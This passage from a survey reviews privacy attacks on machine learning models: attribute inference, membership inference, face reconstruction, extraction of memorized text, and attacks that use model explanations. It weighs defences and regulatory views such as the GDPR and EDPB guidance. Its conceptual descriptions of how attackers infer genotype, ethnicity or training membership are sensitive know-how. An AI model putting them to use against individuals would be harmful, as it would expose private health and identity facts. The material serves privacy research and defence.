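4. A finding that does not depend on a person's data cannot violate that person's privacy.
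5. So the conclusion about Mr. S's cancer risk does not violate his privacy.

Bun and colleagues leave the fourth premise implicit, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. They defend the conclusion by saying that to deny it would be "to define science to be a privacy attack".

The first two premises are uncontroversial. The third also seems largely true of the hospital and census attacks, since little changed when Jayaraman and Evans removed people's records or added noise. It is less true of the steak survey, where a small decision tree had apparently memorized its respondents. The main disagreement is about the fourth premise, which is reasonable if privacy means people's control over the use of their own data, but not if it also means that strangers don't know their genotype.

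Graham Cormode had already challenged this premise in 2011. As Jayaraman and Evans summarize his position, a model creates a privacy risk if it allows more accurate inferences about a person, whether or not that person's record was in the training data. According to Fredrikson and colleagues, Cormode also showed that if a system answers queries about how a sensitive attribute relates to people's other attributes, someone can build a differentially private classifier that accurately predicts the sensitive attribute.

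Jayaraman and Evans add that the relevant facts about the population may not be public. Anyone can apply the well-known fact that smoking causes cancer to Mr. S, but a hospital's model might contain a pattern that nobody outside the hospital knows. Publishing that model would let strangers infer new things about patients. When background records were scarce, the neuron attack beat imputation even on the private hospital network.

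A defender of the fourth premise could answer that the link between smoking and cancer was also once unknown. The first study to report it allowed insurers to make new inferences about every smoker, yet few people would call that study a breach of privacy. So an inference can be new without being a violation. The cases do differ in public benefit, since the discovery about smoking has saved many lives, while a model that happens to reveal patients' ethnicity may do no comparable good.

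Jayaraman and Evans also argue that the source of an inference makes no difference to the person it harms. A woman who loses a job because an employer correctly infers her illness suffers the same loss whether the employer used her own record or a pattern in other people's records. Bun and colleagues could accept this and still say that the wrong lies in what the employer did with the inference.

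Forbidding all such inferences is impractical. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that a database should reveal nothing about a person that someone could not learn without it. Cynthia Dwork later proved that no useful database can meet this standard, and differential privacy was partly a response to her result. Anyone who rejects the fourth premise must therefore decide how much inference is acceptable, and comparing an attack with imputation at least gives them a way to measure it.

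The distinction also affects how people can protect themselves. Someone who worries that a model will memorize her record can refuse to contribute it, but refusing does almost nothing to prevent inferences from population patterns, because the model will learn the same patterns from other people's records. Jayaraman and Evans conclude that the only remaining defenses are to restrict access to the model or limit what it reveals.

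## What reduces the risk, and at what cost?

A model's owner can return less information, weaken the correlations the model learns, make the model answer similar queries in the same way, or limit who can use it. All these measures have drawbacks, and none stops an attacker from guessing from facts that are already public.

### Rounding or hiding the scores

The 2015 face reconstruction attack depends on knowing how a small change to each pixel affects the model's confidence. An attacker who can only send queries has to measure this by changing pixels slightly and comparing the scores. Fredrikson and colleagues tried to block this measurement by rounding the scores of their simplest face-recognition model. With scores rounded to the nearest 0.05, the reconstructed face was no longer recognizable, and with 0.1 the attack produced no image. Rounding probably works because the attack starts from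 a black image, for which a model that recognizes 40 people might give each person a score of about 0.025. That score rounds to zero and stays there after a small change to one pixel, so the attacker can't tell which changes help.

Fredrikson and colleagues did not test an attacker who adapts to the rounding. In *Improving Robustness to Model Inversion Attacks via Mutual Information Regularization*, Wang, Zhang and Jia (2020) found that no amount of rounding the scores or adding random noise to them stopped their attacks on neural networks. Those attacks train a second network to turn the target model's scores back into an image, so they don't rely on measuring tiny changes.

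Rounding also does little against attribute inference when the scores are far apart. Rounding to the nearest 0.1 leaves the high-dose man's scores of 0.80 and 0.60 unchanged, though it would hide a difference between 0.97 and 0.96.

An owner can go further and return only the predicted label. But a doctor then can't tell a confident prediction from a near tie, and some attacks still work. LOMIA and the face attack by Kahla and colleagues don't need scores, and the face attack succeeded for 73% of its targets when Jin and colleagues reran it. Hiding scores gives some protection to people both in and outside the training data, but only against attacks that need the scores.

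In *Purifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues trained a second network on the scores that a model gives to people outside its training data, then used it to make all the model's scores resemble those. They also swapped the labels of some training records so that the model no longer seems more accurate on its training data. They tested the defense against an attack that reconstructs a submitted photograph from its scores. On a face-recognition model, the attack's error rose fourfold, from 0.0114 to 0.0454. On two other datasets, it rose by less than 7%.

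Accuracy on new faces hardly changed, from 77.7% to 77.5%, but accuracy on the training photographs fell from 100% to 77.6%, so the people who supplied the data get a wrong answer more than a fifth of the time. The method mainly hides who was in the training data. Yang and colleagues did not consider attacks like CSMIA, which compare the model's answers to different versions of one record.

### Explanations can give away the input

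Some services also list how much each input contributed to a prediction. If the warfarin patient has A/A, an explanation that compares her with someone who has G/G would list the fixed effect of A/A, −1.70, next to VKORC1, and anyone who saw it could work out her genotype. Shapley values are a common way of dividing a prediction among its inputs. Oksuz and colleagues describe a more general result by Toma and Kikuchi, which shows that exact Shapley values for a linear regression are enough to recover a person's entire record without error.

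In *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations*, Duddu and Boutet (2022) tested neural networks trained on census, criminal justice, law school and credit card data. Their attacker has some background records that include race and sex, collects the model's explanations for those records, and trains an attack model to infer race and sex from the explanations. The table gives F1 scores, with ranges covering four explanation methods. The figures for predictions come from an earlier study with the same set-up.

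| Data and attribute | Race and sex are inputs: predictions | Race and sex are inputs: explanations | Inputs exclude them: predictions | Inputs exclude them: explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, race | 0.91 | 0.95–0.97 | 0.90 | 0.92–0.94 |
| Census, sex | 0.79 | 0.91–0.96 | 0.80 | 0.82–0.85 |
| Reoffending, race | 0.69 | 0.95–1.00 | 0.64 | 0.63–0.65 |
| Reoffending, sex | 0.89 | 0.95–0.99 | 0.88 | 0.86–0.89 |
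| Law school, race | 0.97 | 0.93–0.99 | 0.96 | 0.93–0.96 |
| Law school, sex | 0.72 | 0.56–0.99 | 0.72 | 0.54–0.70 |
| Credit, race | 0.81 | 0.80–0.81 | 0.81 | 0.79–0.81 |
| Credit, sex | 0.75 | 0.73–0.74 | 0.75 | 0.72–0.74 |

When race and sex are inputs, explanations can leak far more about them than predictions do, most clearly for race in the reoffending data. Most of this difference between explanations and predictions disappears when race and sex are excluded from the inputs.

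Some of the high scores are little evidence that an attack works. Judging by the precision and recall, about 60% of people in the credit data probably had the sex the attacker was looking for, so an attacker who flagged everyone would score 0.75, as high as any attack in the last row.

### Why dropping the attribute may not be enough

Leaving the sensitive attribute out of the inputs stops CAI and similar attacks, because the attacker has nowhere to enter the candidate values. But other attacks can still infer it from correlated attributes. When race and sex were left out of the census data, attacks on explanations still inferred sex with 78% to 80% precision, compared with 69% for the attack on predictions, though their recall was slightly lower. Job title and marital status are correlated with sex, and the explanations show how the model used them.

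Duddu and Boutet report that race and sex have almost no correlation with the other attributes, and take this as a sign that the model memorized private information. Memorization can't explain the results for models that never received race or sex. Those models' explanations depend only on the other attributes, so any information they reveal about a person's sex was already in those attributes. An attacker who knows them could impute sex directly, using the same background records that the attack requires.

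The danger is greater when someone sees an explanation without the record behind it, such as when a customer shares the explanation or a company loses it in a breach. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack by Luo and colleagues, tested on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. The attacker first submits invented records to learn how inputs relate to Shapley values, then uses another customer's explanation to reconstruct that customer's inputs. The attack works even if the customer isn't in the training data, so defences that stop a model from memorizing its training records don't help. Turning explanations off removes the easiest route, but an attacker can sometimes build an approximate explanation from the predictions.

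Dropping an attribute can also defeat the purpose of the model. A warfarin model without VKORC1 would lose much of what genetic testing adds.

### Penalizing what the output reveals

An early attempt to keep the attribute but weaken its influence worked only for decision trees. Fredrikson and colleagues controlled how early the steak-survey tree could split on the infidelity question. When the tree split on that question first, it predicted steak preferences best, and the white-box attack was only 1% more accurate than always guessing "No". This result is encouraging but weak evidence, because the original attack also barely beat that baseline and still exposed about a dozen people.

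Wang and colleagues proposed a method for many kinds of model, called mutual information regularization. Ordinary training minimizes the model's prediction error. Theirs minimizes

average prediction error + λ · I(X; Ŷ)

where X is the person's record, Ŷ is the model's output, and I(X; Ŷ) is their mutual information, which measures how much the output reveals about the record. A larger λ gives more weight to privacy. The mutual information is

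I(X; Ŷ) = H(Ŷ) − H(Ŷ | X)

H(Ŷ) is the uncertainty about the output before the record is known, and H(Ŷ | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If a model always gives the same answer to the same record, the second term is zero, so the penalty just favours less varied answers. If a dosing model outputs "high" for half of all patients, its label carries 1 bit of information. If it outputs "high" for 90% of them, the label carries 0.47 bits. If it outputs "high" for everyone, the label carries no information and the model is useless.

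This shows why protecting privacy in this way usually reduces accuracy. A model that always picks the right one of two equally common classes must reveal a full bit about each record, and revealing any less causes mistakes. Confidence scores leave more room for improvement because they can carry details about a person that are irrelevant to the label. A light penalty can remove some of those details with little loss of accuracy, but a heavier one starts to remove information its predictions depend on.

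Mutual information is hard to calculate exactly, so Wang and colleagues used approximations. For decision trees, they subtracted λ times H(Ŷ) from the score used to choose splits. For neural networks, they added noise at an intermediate layer and penalized how much that layer reveals about the record. The output depends on the record only through that layer, so it can't reveal more than the layer does.

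In their tests, the penalty balanced accuracy and protection better than differential privacy did against every attack. In one comparison, a face-recognition network trained with the penalty was 80.8% accurate, and one trained with differential privacy was 81.4% accurate. Reconstructions from the first looked almost nothing like the targets, while those from the second kept many of their facial features. The attacks worked about equally well on training and test records, and the penalty is meant to protect the whole population. However, it only reduces the attacks' success, and more accurate models were still more vulnerable whichever defence they used.

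Kabir and colleagues found that the penalty can leave some groups exposed. In census data where income and marital status were correlated at 0.4 among men and 0.1 among women, the penalty narrowed the gap in attack success only when it was strong enough to greatly reduce accuracy. Applying it only to the more exposed group helped a little against CSMIA but not against LOMIA.

### Changing the training data

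Kabir and colleagues propose a defence that changes the data before training. The owner calculates the correlation between the label and the sensitive attribute in each group, finds the group with the weakest correlation, and removes records from the other groups until their correlations match it.

For example, if 375 of 500 high earners and 125 of 500 low earners are married, the correlation between income and marital status is 0.5. Keeping 125 people from each combination of income and marital status removes the correlation but discards half of the records. In Kabir and colleagues' comparison of men and women, the owner kept two thirds of the records.

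The table shows the gap in attack accuracy between the most and least exposed groups, in percentage points, before and after the defence:

| Data and grouping | CSMIA gap | LOMIA gap | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census, by sex | 12.5 → 2.1 | 15.0 → 3.6 | Men 73.2% → 73.9%, women 78.2% → 77.9% |
| Census, by state | 22.9 → 10.9 | 26.8 → 7.6 | 73.2% → 74.0% |
| Hospital records, by patient status | 17.3 → 7.3 | 20.5 → 4.3 | 75.1% → 75.2% |

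The most exposed groups became safer from attacks on the model. CSMIA's accuracy fell from 73.8% to 62.9% in the worst-affected state, and from 72.6% to 59.1% in the worst-affected hospital group. The models lost almost no accuracy, probably because the other attributes predicted the label well enough.

The defence reduces what the model reveals about anyone in a group, including people outside the training data. It can't change the correlation between income and marital status, so an attacker who guesses marital status from income alone would be just as accurate after the defence.

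Removing records until genotype and dose were uncorrelated would also be a poor choice for warfarin, because the model would not adjust the dose for genotype and patients could get the wrong dose. The method suits attributes that contribute little to the prediction. The owner has to know the values of those attributes and decide in advance which attribute and which groups to protect.

### Giving similar people the same answer

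Jin and colleagues take a different approach in their proposal, Robust Privacy, which leaves the trained model alone and changes how it answers queries. A record x has (R, α)-Robust Privacy if, with probability at least 1 − α, the model gives the same label to every record x′ within a distance R of x:

f(x′) = f(x) whenever ‖x′ − x‖ < R

The guarantee limits how often an attacker can tell the real record from one close to it. The attacker picks the close record, a coin toss decides which of the two is submitted, and the attacker sees only the resulting label. If both records would get the same label, the attacker can only guess. The labels differ with probability at most α, so the attacker is right at most 1/2 + α/2 of the time, or 50.5% when α = 0.01.

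To achieve this, the service makes many copies of each query, adds random noise to each copy, and returns the label that the model gives most often. The more one-sided the vote, the larger the radius:

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Here σ is the amount of noise, p_A is a lower bound on the winning label's share of the vote, p_B is an upper bound on the runner-up's share, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. If p_A is 90% and p_B is 10%, R is about 1.28σ.

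Jin and colleagues tested this on a model that flags insurance customers as high-risk. The attacker knows everything about a customer except age, sees the "high-risk" label, and tries different ages to find the youngest that still gets that label. Without protection, the typical range of possible ages, counting down from 60, was 23.5 years, and the model's accuracy was 100%. A moderate setting widened the range to 27.7 years and lowered accuracy to 92.9%. The most noise widened it to 30.0 years but lowered accuracy considerably, to 84.2%.

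The results for faces were much better. The table shows the label-only attack on a network that recognizes 1,000 celebrities:

| Defence | Network's accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 73% |
| Robust Privacy, σ = 0.03 | 100% | 44% |
| Robust Privacy, σ = 0.05 | 98.4% | 21% |
| Robust Privacy, σ = 0.08 | 81.6% | 8% |
| Differential privacy, least noise | 97.3% | 44% |
| Differential privacy, more noise | 61.7% | 17% |
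| Replacing some labels at random | 95.4% | 71% |

With still more noise, attack success fell to 4%. The attack relies on small changes to a face that alter the predicted name, and Robust Privacy stops many of those changes from altering it. Jin and colleagues used the attack's recommended settings, so an attacker who knew about the defence and took larger steps might do better. The network's perfect accuracy without a defence suggests that the test photographs were easy for it, perhaps because it had trained on them.

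Each answer required 100 runs of the model in the face test and up to 5,000 in the insurance test. Using more copies improved both accuracy and privacy, so an owner can gain some protection by using more computing time.

Robust Privacy can protect people in the training data and anyone else whose record someone submits. It works better for attributes like age than for attributes like genotype. Ages 40 and 41 are close together, but no values lie between A/G and A/A, so the radius has to be large enough to reach from one genotype to the other. The model then gives the patient the same label whichever genotype she has, which is a problem if her genotype should affect her dose. The guarantee also covers only what the predicted label reveals. An attacker who knows her true dose and how common each genotype is can still make a good guess at her genotype.

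### Limiting who can use the model

Keeping a model's internal details private helps most when those details give an attacker a large advantage, as the branch counts did in the marriage survey and the neurons did in the hospital network. Letting people query the model but not download it protects people both inside and outside the training data from these two attacks.

Restricting access can also make an attack too slow to be practical. For a face image with about 10,000 pixels, Fredrikson and colleagues needed about 20,000 queries to estimate a single gradient. At 0.07 seconds per query, that takes over 20 minutes, and the search needs thousands of steps. They estimated that recovering one face from either of their neural networks would take 50 to 80 days, compared with minutes with full access.

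Limiting queries helps much less against attribute inference, because CAI needs only two queries to infer a yes-or-no attribute, and two queries look like ordinary use. Oksuz and colleagues point out that attackers can also spread their queries over several accounts. Simple models are especially hard to keep secret. For a linear model, a single explanation that includes the gradient reveals every input's weight.

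Someone who can make enough queries can also train a copy of a more complex model and then attack the copy without limits. Robust Privacy does not prevent this copying. In Jin and colleagues' tests, the copies got worse mainly when the protected model did.

Stored explanations need separate safeguards, because limiting queries doesn't help once an explanation has leaked. Oksuz and colleagues recommend encrypting stored explanations, restricting and logging access to them, and deleting them after a set time. Limiting access to a model also makes it harder to verify. Doctors and other researchers can check a published dosing formula themselves, but they have to trust the owner of a model they can only query.

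## Which privacy attacks pose the larger practical risk?

Every defence reduces accuracy, adds computing time or limits openness, so a model's owner has to decide which attacks to guard against first. Researchers disagree about the order, partly because they are answering different questions. The best attack for testing a model may not be the one that people are most likely to try, or the one that does the most damage when it works.

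### What each attack needs and what it yields

| Attack | What the attacker must already have | How reliable the result is for one person | Harm if it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | The complete record and, usually, data for training comparison models | Often low, but much higher against some overfitted models | Shows that the person belongs to the group the data came from, such as patients with one disease |
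| Attribute inference | Most of the record and usually the true label | Often little better than imputation | Reveals an undisclosed fact about a known person |
| Typical instance reconstruction | A class label, usually full access to the model, and public images | A good likeness for some targets, but the attacker may not know which | Reveals a named person's face, but nobody in particular if many people share the class |
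| Extraction of stored text or images | Many queries to a model that generates text or images | Can be exact, but the attacker can rarely choose whose data comes out | Reveals names, contact details or other private material |

It is harder to establish whether these attacks have happened outside research. In *Algorithms that Remember*, Veale, Binns and Edwards (2018) wrote that they knew of no documented case of model inversion or membership inference "in the wild", and that it was unclear how well the attacks would work in practice. That statement is now eight years old. A lack of reported cases would be weak evidence of safety, because CAI's two queries look like ordinary use and an attack on a downloaded model leaves no trace for the model's owner to find.

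MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue that links attacks on AI systems to documented examples, has entries for membership inference, model inversion and data leaks from language models. According to Kiribuchi and colleagues, it has none for attribute inference.

People can extract personal data from some models by accident, just by using them. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, cites research showing this in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024).

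### Three ways to rank them

Membership inference arguably comes first because testing for it can stand in for many other tests. For example, if a language model reproduces a patient's letter word for word, and a model trained without the letter would almost never do so, then extracting the letter also shows that it was in the training data. The same reasoning applies to any attack that works better on people in the training data than on others. If no possible membership test works on a model, none of these attacks can work either.

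However, an auditor can run only existing tests, so a model that passes them may still be unsafe. Zhao and colleagues also found models that revealed membership but almost no exact attributes, so failing one test doesn't prove that a model leaks anything else.

Membership tests are also easy to get wrong. The UVA Security Research Group's *Reassessing EMNLP 2024's Best Paper* warns that the members and non-members in a test must come from the same distribution. If all the members are old news articles and all the non-members are recent ones, an attack can score well just by detecting an article's age.

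Jayaraman and Evans call attribute inference "a more direct privacy concern than membership inference", and Zhao and colleagues call it "perhaps a more likely attack in practice". This is plausible as a claim about motive, because someone who knows a colleague's age, job and home town is more likely to want to learn about the colleague's health than to ask whether a record they already hold was in a dataset. But neither paper measures how often people attempt either attack, and both found that attackers who can only query a model often gain little from it. The model may therefore be of little help in the attack that people most want to carry out.

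Extraction gives an attacker real data. TDWI's *What Is Inference Privacy* (2026), a guide from a data-industry education group, calls it the most direct violation of this kind. It cites a 2021 study that extracted hundreds of memorized passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, including people's names and contact details. Imputation can't explain this result, because nobody can guess a stranger's phone number from population statistics. An attacker can also call an extracted number to check that it is real.

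However, extraction works only on models that can output their training data. A warfarin model that returns a dose cannot output a patient's record. The hundreds of passages extracted from GPT-2 were also a tiny part of its training text, so an attacker looking for one particular person would probably have found nothing.

These positions are mostly compatible. Membership inference can be the best audit even if attribute inference is the most tempting attack and extraction does the most damage when it succeeds. The positions conflict over whether a model that passes every membership test is safe. Someone who counts only leaks about training records would call it safe, but Jayaraman and Evans would disagree, because a neural network they trained on hospital data with differential privacy still helped an attacker find Hispanic patients.

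### How the order changes with the model

The next table gives a rough ranking for a hospital model trained on private records, a model trained on public census-like records, and a face recognizer whose weights have leaked.

| Attack | Hospital model | Census-like model | Leaked face recognizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | High if all the patients have one sensitive condition, otherwise low | Low | Low, because the list of classes may already name everyone |
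| Attribute inference | High with full access and little background data, lower with queries only | Low, because public data work as well | Low, because an attacker with a photograph can look at it |
| Typical instance reconstruction | Low | Low | High |
| Extraction | Low for a classifier, high for a language model trained on patients' notes | Low | Low |

For the hospital model, the danger of membership inference depends on how the hospital chose the patients. The attacker already has the whole record, so if the record lists a diagnosis and an operation, learning that it was in a hospital dataset adds little. If the record contains only age, weight and a few genotypes, but everyone in the dataset has HIV, membership reveals the diagnosis.

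The risk from attribute inference depends on access. Jayaraman and Evans used decision trees to combine each of their attacks with imputation, then measured what share of the 100 patients ranked most likely to be Hispanic actually were (the positive predictive value, or PPV). About 28% of all the patients were Hispanic.

| Attacker's background records | Imputation alone | With queries to the model | With access to its neurons |
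|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

An attacker with 50 records who could only query the model was right about a third of the time, barely better than picking patients at random. With access to the model's neurons, the attacker was right half the time. That is too unreliable to establish one patient's ethnicity, but it could harm people if someone used these guesses to decide whom to investigate or refuse insurance. Attribute inference is therefore a greater risk for a hospital that publishes its model's weights than for one that only answers queries.

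Typical instance reconstruction poses the least risk here, because a class such as "appendix removal" covers many patients. If the hospital instead trained a language model on doctors' notes, extraction would be the largest risk, because the notes contain whole sentences about named people.

### When the data are already public

On the census data, an imputer given 5,000 records did better than the attack on the neurons. Anyone can download far more records than that, so the model adds little to what an attacker could already infer.

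Learning that a record was in a public file is rarely harmful. Membership inference also tends to work badly on models with only two classes, such as high and low income. One possible reason, according to Zhao and colleagues, is that training records in a class are harder to tell from other records if the model assigns that class to the vast majority of possible inputs.

Published statistics can pose a greater privacy risk than a trained model. Each table limits what the original records could have been, and with enough accurate tables only one set of records may fit. *Research highlights*, by the privacy consultant who blogs as Ted, describes a test attack that the US Census Bureau ran on its own 2010 tables. For 70% of census blocks, which contained 97 million people, the tables allowed only one possible set of records. An attacker could therefore reconstruct those records with certainty,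 but would need another step to link them to names.

An attacker can be certain about some records even when the tables allow several solutions. One method is to run the reconstruction many times and rank records by how often they appear. Another is to propose a claim, such as "exactly one person aged 70 lives in this block", and try to prove that it holds in every possible solution.

Francis objected that a well-known census attack did no better than assigning everyone the majority race or ethnicity. This objection has less force for some other attributes. Ted describes how Keyes and Flaxman showed that an attacker could compare reconstructions from successive releases to find people whose recorded gender had changed. Guessing the majority answer, "no change", for everyone would find none of them. Steed and colleagues showed that public statistics could reveal which families in subsidized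 housing had more people living with them than the rules allowed, which could lead to eviction.

### When a face recognizer leaks

Typical instance reconstruction is most dangerous against the leaked face recognizer, because each class is one person and the attacker has the full access that the best attacks need. Limiting queries no longer helps, and the owner can't take the weights back. But the quality of the reconstructions still varies widely, as Ho and colleagues' rescoring showed.

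The harm also depends on who is in the data. Even a blurred likeness could endanger a protected witness, whereas a reconstruction of a celebrity's face reveals nothing new.

A leaked face recognizer can do harm without any attack. If the file lists the classes by name, anyone who has it can see who was in the training data. They can also use the recognizer as intended, giving it a photograph of a stranger and getting back a name. For most people in the dataset, this is probably a greater danger than having their face reconstructed.

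### Using one attack to strengthen another

Attackers can combine methods. In *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested combinations of attacks on image classifiers.

One combined attack used distribution inference to improve attribute inference. This form of attribute inference differs from CAI because the attacker already has the whole image and full access to the network. The attacker runs labelled images through the network and trains a second classifier to recognize an attribute from the values in the network's second-to-last layer. If the labelled images contain too many of one kind, this classifier may learn to give the same answer every time. The attacker therefore first infers how common the attribute was in the network's training data, then uses that estimate to choose a better-balanced set of images.

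The table shows the accuracy of attribute inference with and without this step. The attacker tried to infer whether a face had arched eyebrows, whether an object was an animal, and whether a scene was indoors.

| Images | Network | Attribute inference alone | With distribution inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | DenseNet121 | 71.2% | 78.0% |
| Faces | ResNet18 | 73.6% | 77.2% |
| Faces | VGG19 | 66.4% | 74.7% |
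| Objects | DenseNet121 | 91.1% | 92.9% |
| Objects | ResNet18 | 50.0% | 89.4% |
| Objects | VGG19 | 90.5% | 92.1% |
| Scenes | DenseNet121 | 50.0% | 92.1% |
| Scenes | ResNet18 | 50.0% | 89.5% |
| Scenes | VGG19 | 91.0% | 93.7% |

In the three cases that rose from 50% to about 90%, the original attack had an F1 score of 0.667. On evenly split data, an attacker who puts every image in the same category gets that score, so the extra step repaired an attack that had failed completely. In the other six cases, it added between 2 and 8 percentage points.

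We can also learn little about privacy from these results, since someone who has a photograph can see the eyebrows. But they show that a network's inner layers can retain details unrelated to its task, which would matter more if an attacker obtained the values from those layers without the photograph.

The second combination is more worrying. To test whether an image was in the training data, the attacker measures how much the image has to change before the network's prediction changes. This distance tends to differ between training images and others. Adding it to an ordinary membership test on the object images raised the test's accuracy from 66.4% to 85.1% for ResNet18.

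Accuracy understates the difference for an attacker who wants to be sure about a few people. Liu and colleagues also measured the share of members an attacker finds while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of non-members. For one network trained on scenes, that share rose from 0.1% to 49%.

Suppose an attacker has 10,000 records, of which 100 were in the training data. At these rates, the ordinary test would flag about ten non-members and probably no members. The combined test would flag the same ten non-members and 49 members, so 83% of the people it flagged would be in the training data. If that data came from patients with a rare disease, this would be a serious leak. However, the attacker in the experiment had full access to the network and already knew some of its training images, and it's unclear whether the method would work as well on medical records.

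### Guessing attributes from someone's writing

A language model can infer private facts about a person even if its training data included nothing about them. Someone can paste a stranger's posts into the model and ask where the author lives, how old they are or what illness they might have. If a woman complains online about frequent clotting tests and having to watch how much spinach she eats, the model can infer from general medical knowledge alone that she is probably taking warfarin.

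The EDPB's opinion cites *Beyond Memorization* (2024), in which Staab and colleagues used language models to infer attributes such as location and income from people's Reddit posts. Models have improved greatly since then, so current ones can probably infer such attributes from subtler clues.

This attack requires much less than the others, since the attacker needs no true label, nearly complete record or special access to the model. Most of the defences described earlier don't help. Differential privacy limits what a model learns from each training record, but here the clues come from the text the attacker pastes in. For the same reason, removing the woman's posts from the training data wouldn't help.

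The imputation test still applies, but here a fair baseline is what a careful human reader could infer from the same posts. Even a model no more accurate than that reader makes it affordable to draw these inferences about thousands of people. For someone who writes a lot online, this may be a greater practical risk than any attack on a model trained on their records.

### How official bodies treat these attacks

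According to Kiribuchi and colleagues, the 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning groups attacks first by the type of AI system and then by the attacker's goal. In their comparison, attribute inference, model inversion and data reconstruction all fall under the heading "Reconstruction", while membership inference, property inference and data extraction have separate headings. So a company that says it has tested for reconstruction might have tried to recover faces without checking whether an attacker could infer someone's genotype.

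European regulators instead ask whether the model itself contains personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people and gives them rights over it, including the rights to see it, have it erased and object to its use. Companies have usually treated a trained model as their intellectual property, outside most of these rules.

Veale and colleagues argued in 2018 that this could be wrong for some models:

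1. Replacing the names in a dataset with codes doesn't take it outside the law, because someone with additional information can still connect the records to people.
2. A model that is vulnerable to inversion is similar. The model acts as the coded dataset, and what the attacker already knows about people acts as the key.
3. In a 2016 case called Breyer, the EU's highest court decided that data can be personal even if different organizations hold the data and the information needed to identify someone.
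4. An invertible model can therefore be personal data even if its holder doesn't have the key.

The second step is the most open to challenge. Their definition of inversion requires the attacker to recover attributes more accurately for people in the training data than for others. That fits the steak survey's decision tree, but in the warfarin study the difference was only about 3 percentage points. They also cite the 95% success rate from the 2015 face line-ups, which only the best-performing workers achieved.

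If the argument is right, a company that passed on such a model without a legal basis might have committed a data breach once someone inverted it. People could also ask the company to erase them from the model, which might mean retraining it. Veale and colleagues themselves called it "disconnected and arbitrary" to make people's rights depend on a security flaw, because a model that can't be inverted can still profile people harmfully.

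The EDPB took up the question in its 2024 opinion, after a request from the Irish regulator. It decided that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and that regulators should judge each case separately. A model counts as anonymous only if two things are very unlikely, taking into account all the means that someone could reasonably be expected to use:

- Someone extracts personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model.
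- Someone obtains such data by querying it, whether or not they meant to.

Regulators should consider the cost, time and technology an attack requires. They can expect more testing of a model that anyone can download than of one that only employees can use. A model built to reveal training data about particular people, such as one that imitates someone's voice, can't be anonymous. In a webinar, the EDPB (2025) listed attacks a supposedly anonymous model should resist, including attribute and membership inference, model inversion, reconstruction and the repetition of training data.

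### Would an inferred attribute count?

Both conditions in the opinion concern people whose data trained the model. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft adopted in July 2026, deal more directly with inferences about everyone else. They cover anonymous data in general, but under the 2024 opinion, regulators should use the EDPB's latest anonymization guidance when they assess models. Public consultation ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

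Under the draft, an inference counts against a claim of anonymity only if it is about one identifiable person, could affect that person's rights or interests, and relies on the data in question. It doesn't count if someone could have drawn it from general knowledge or from information about the general population. In one of the draft's examples, a bank uses anonymized loan records to predict that a new applicant won't repay a loan. The applicant was never in the records, so the prediction doesn't make the records personal data.

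When nobody can trace how an inference came about, the draft suggests producing the data twice, once with the person's record and once without it. If the inference works only with the record, the data relate to that person. Jayaraman and Evans ran a similar experiment, in which they removed vulnerable hospital patients from the training data and retrained the model. Most of those patients were just as exposed afterward, so the inferences about them would probably not count as data relating to them.

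For the rest, a single comparison would be unreliable because retraining also changes a network in random ways. A regulator would need to repeat the test many times before attributing a difference to one patient's record.

The draft also gives little protection against a model that reveals a population pattern nobody outside the hospital knew. If the model would have learned the pattern without a particular patient's data, an inference about that patient doesn't make the model personal data, however new or damaging the inference is. But the inferred fact is personal data, so an employer who used the model to infer a job applicant's illness would have to follow the GDPR when storing or acting on that inference.
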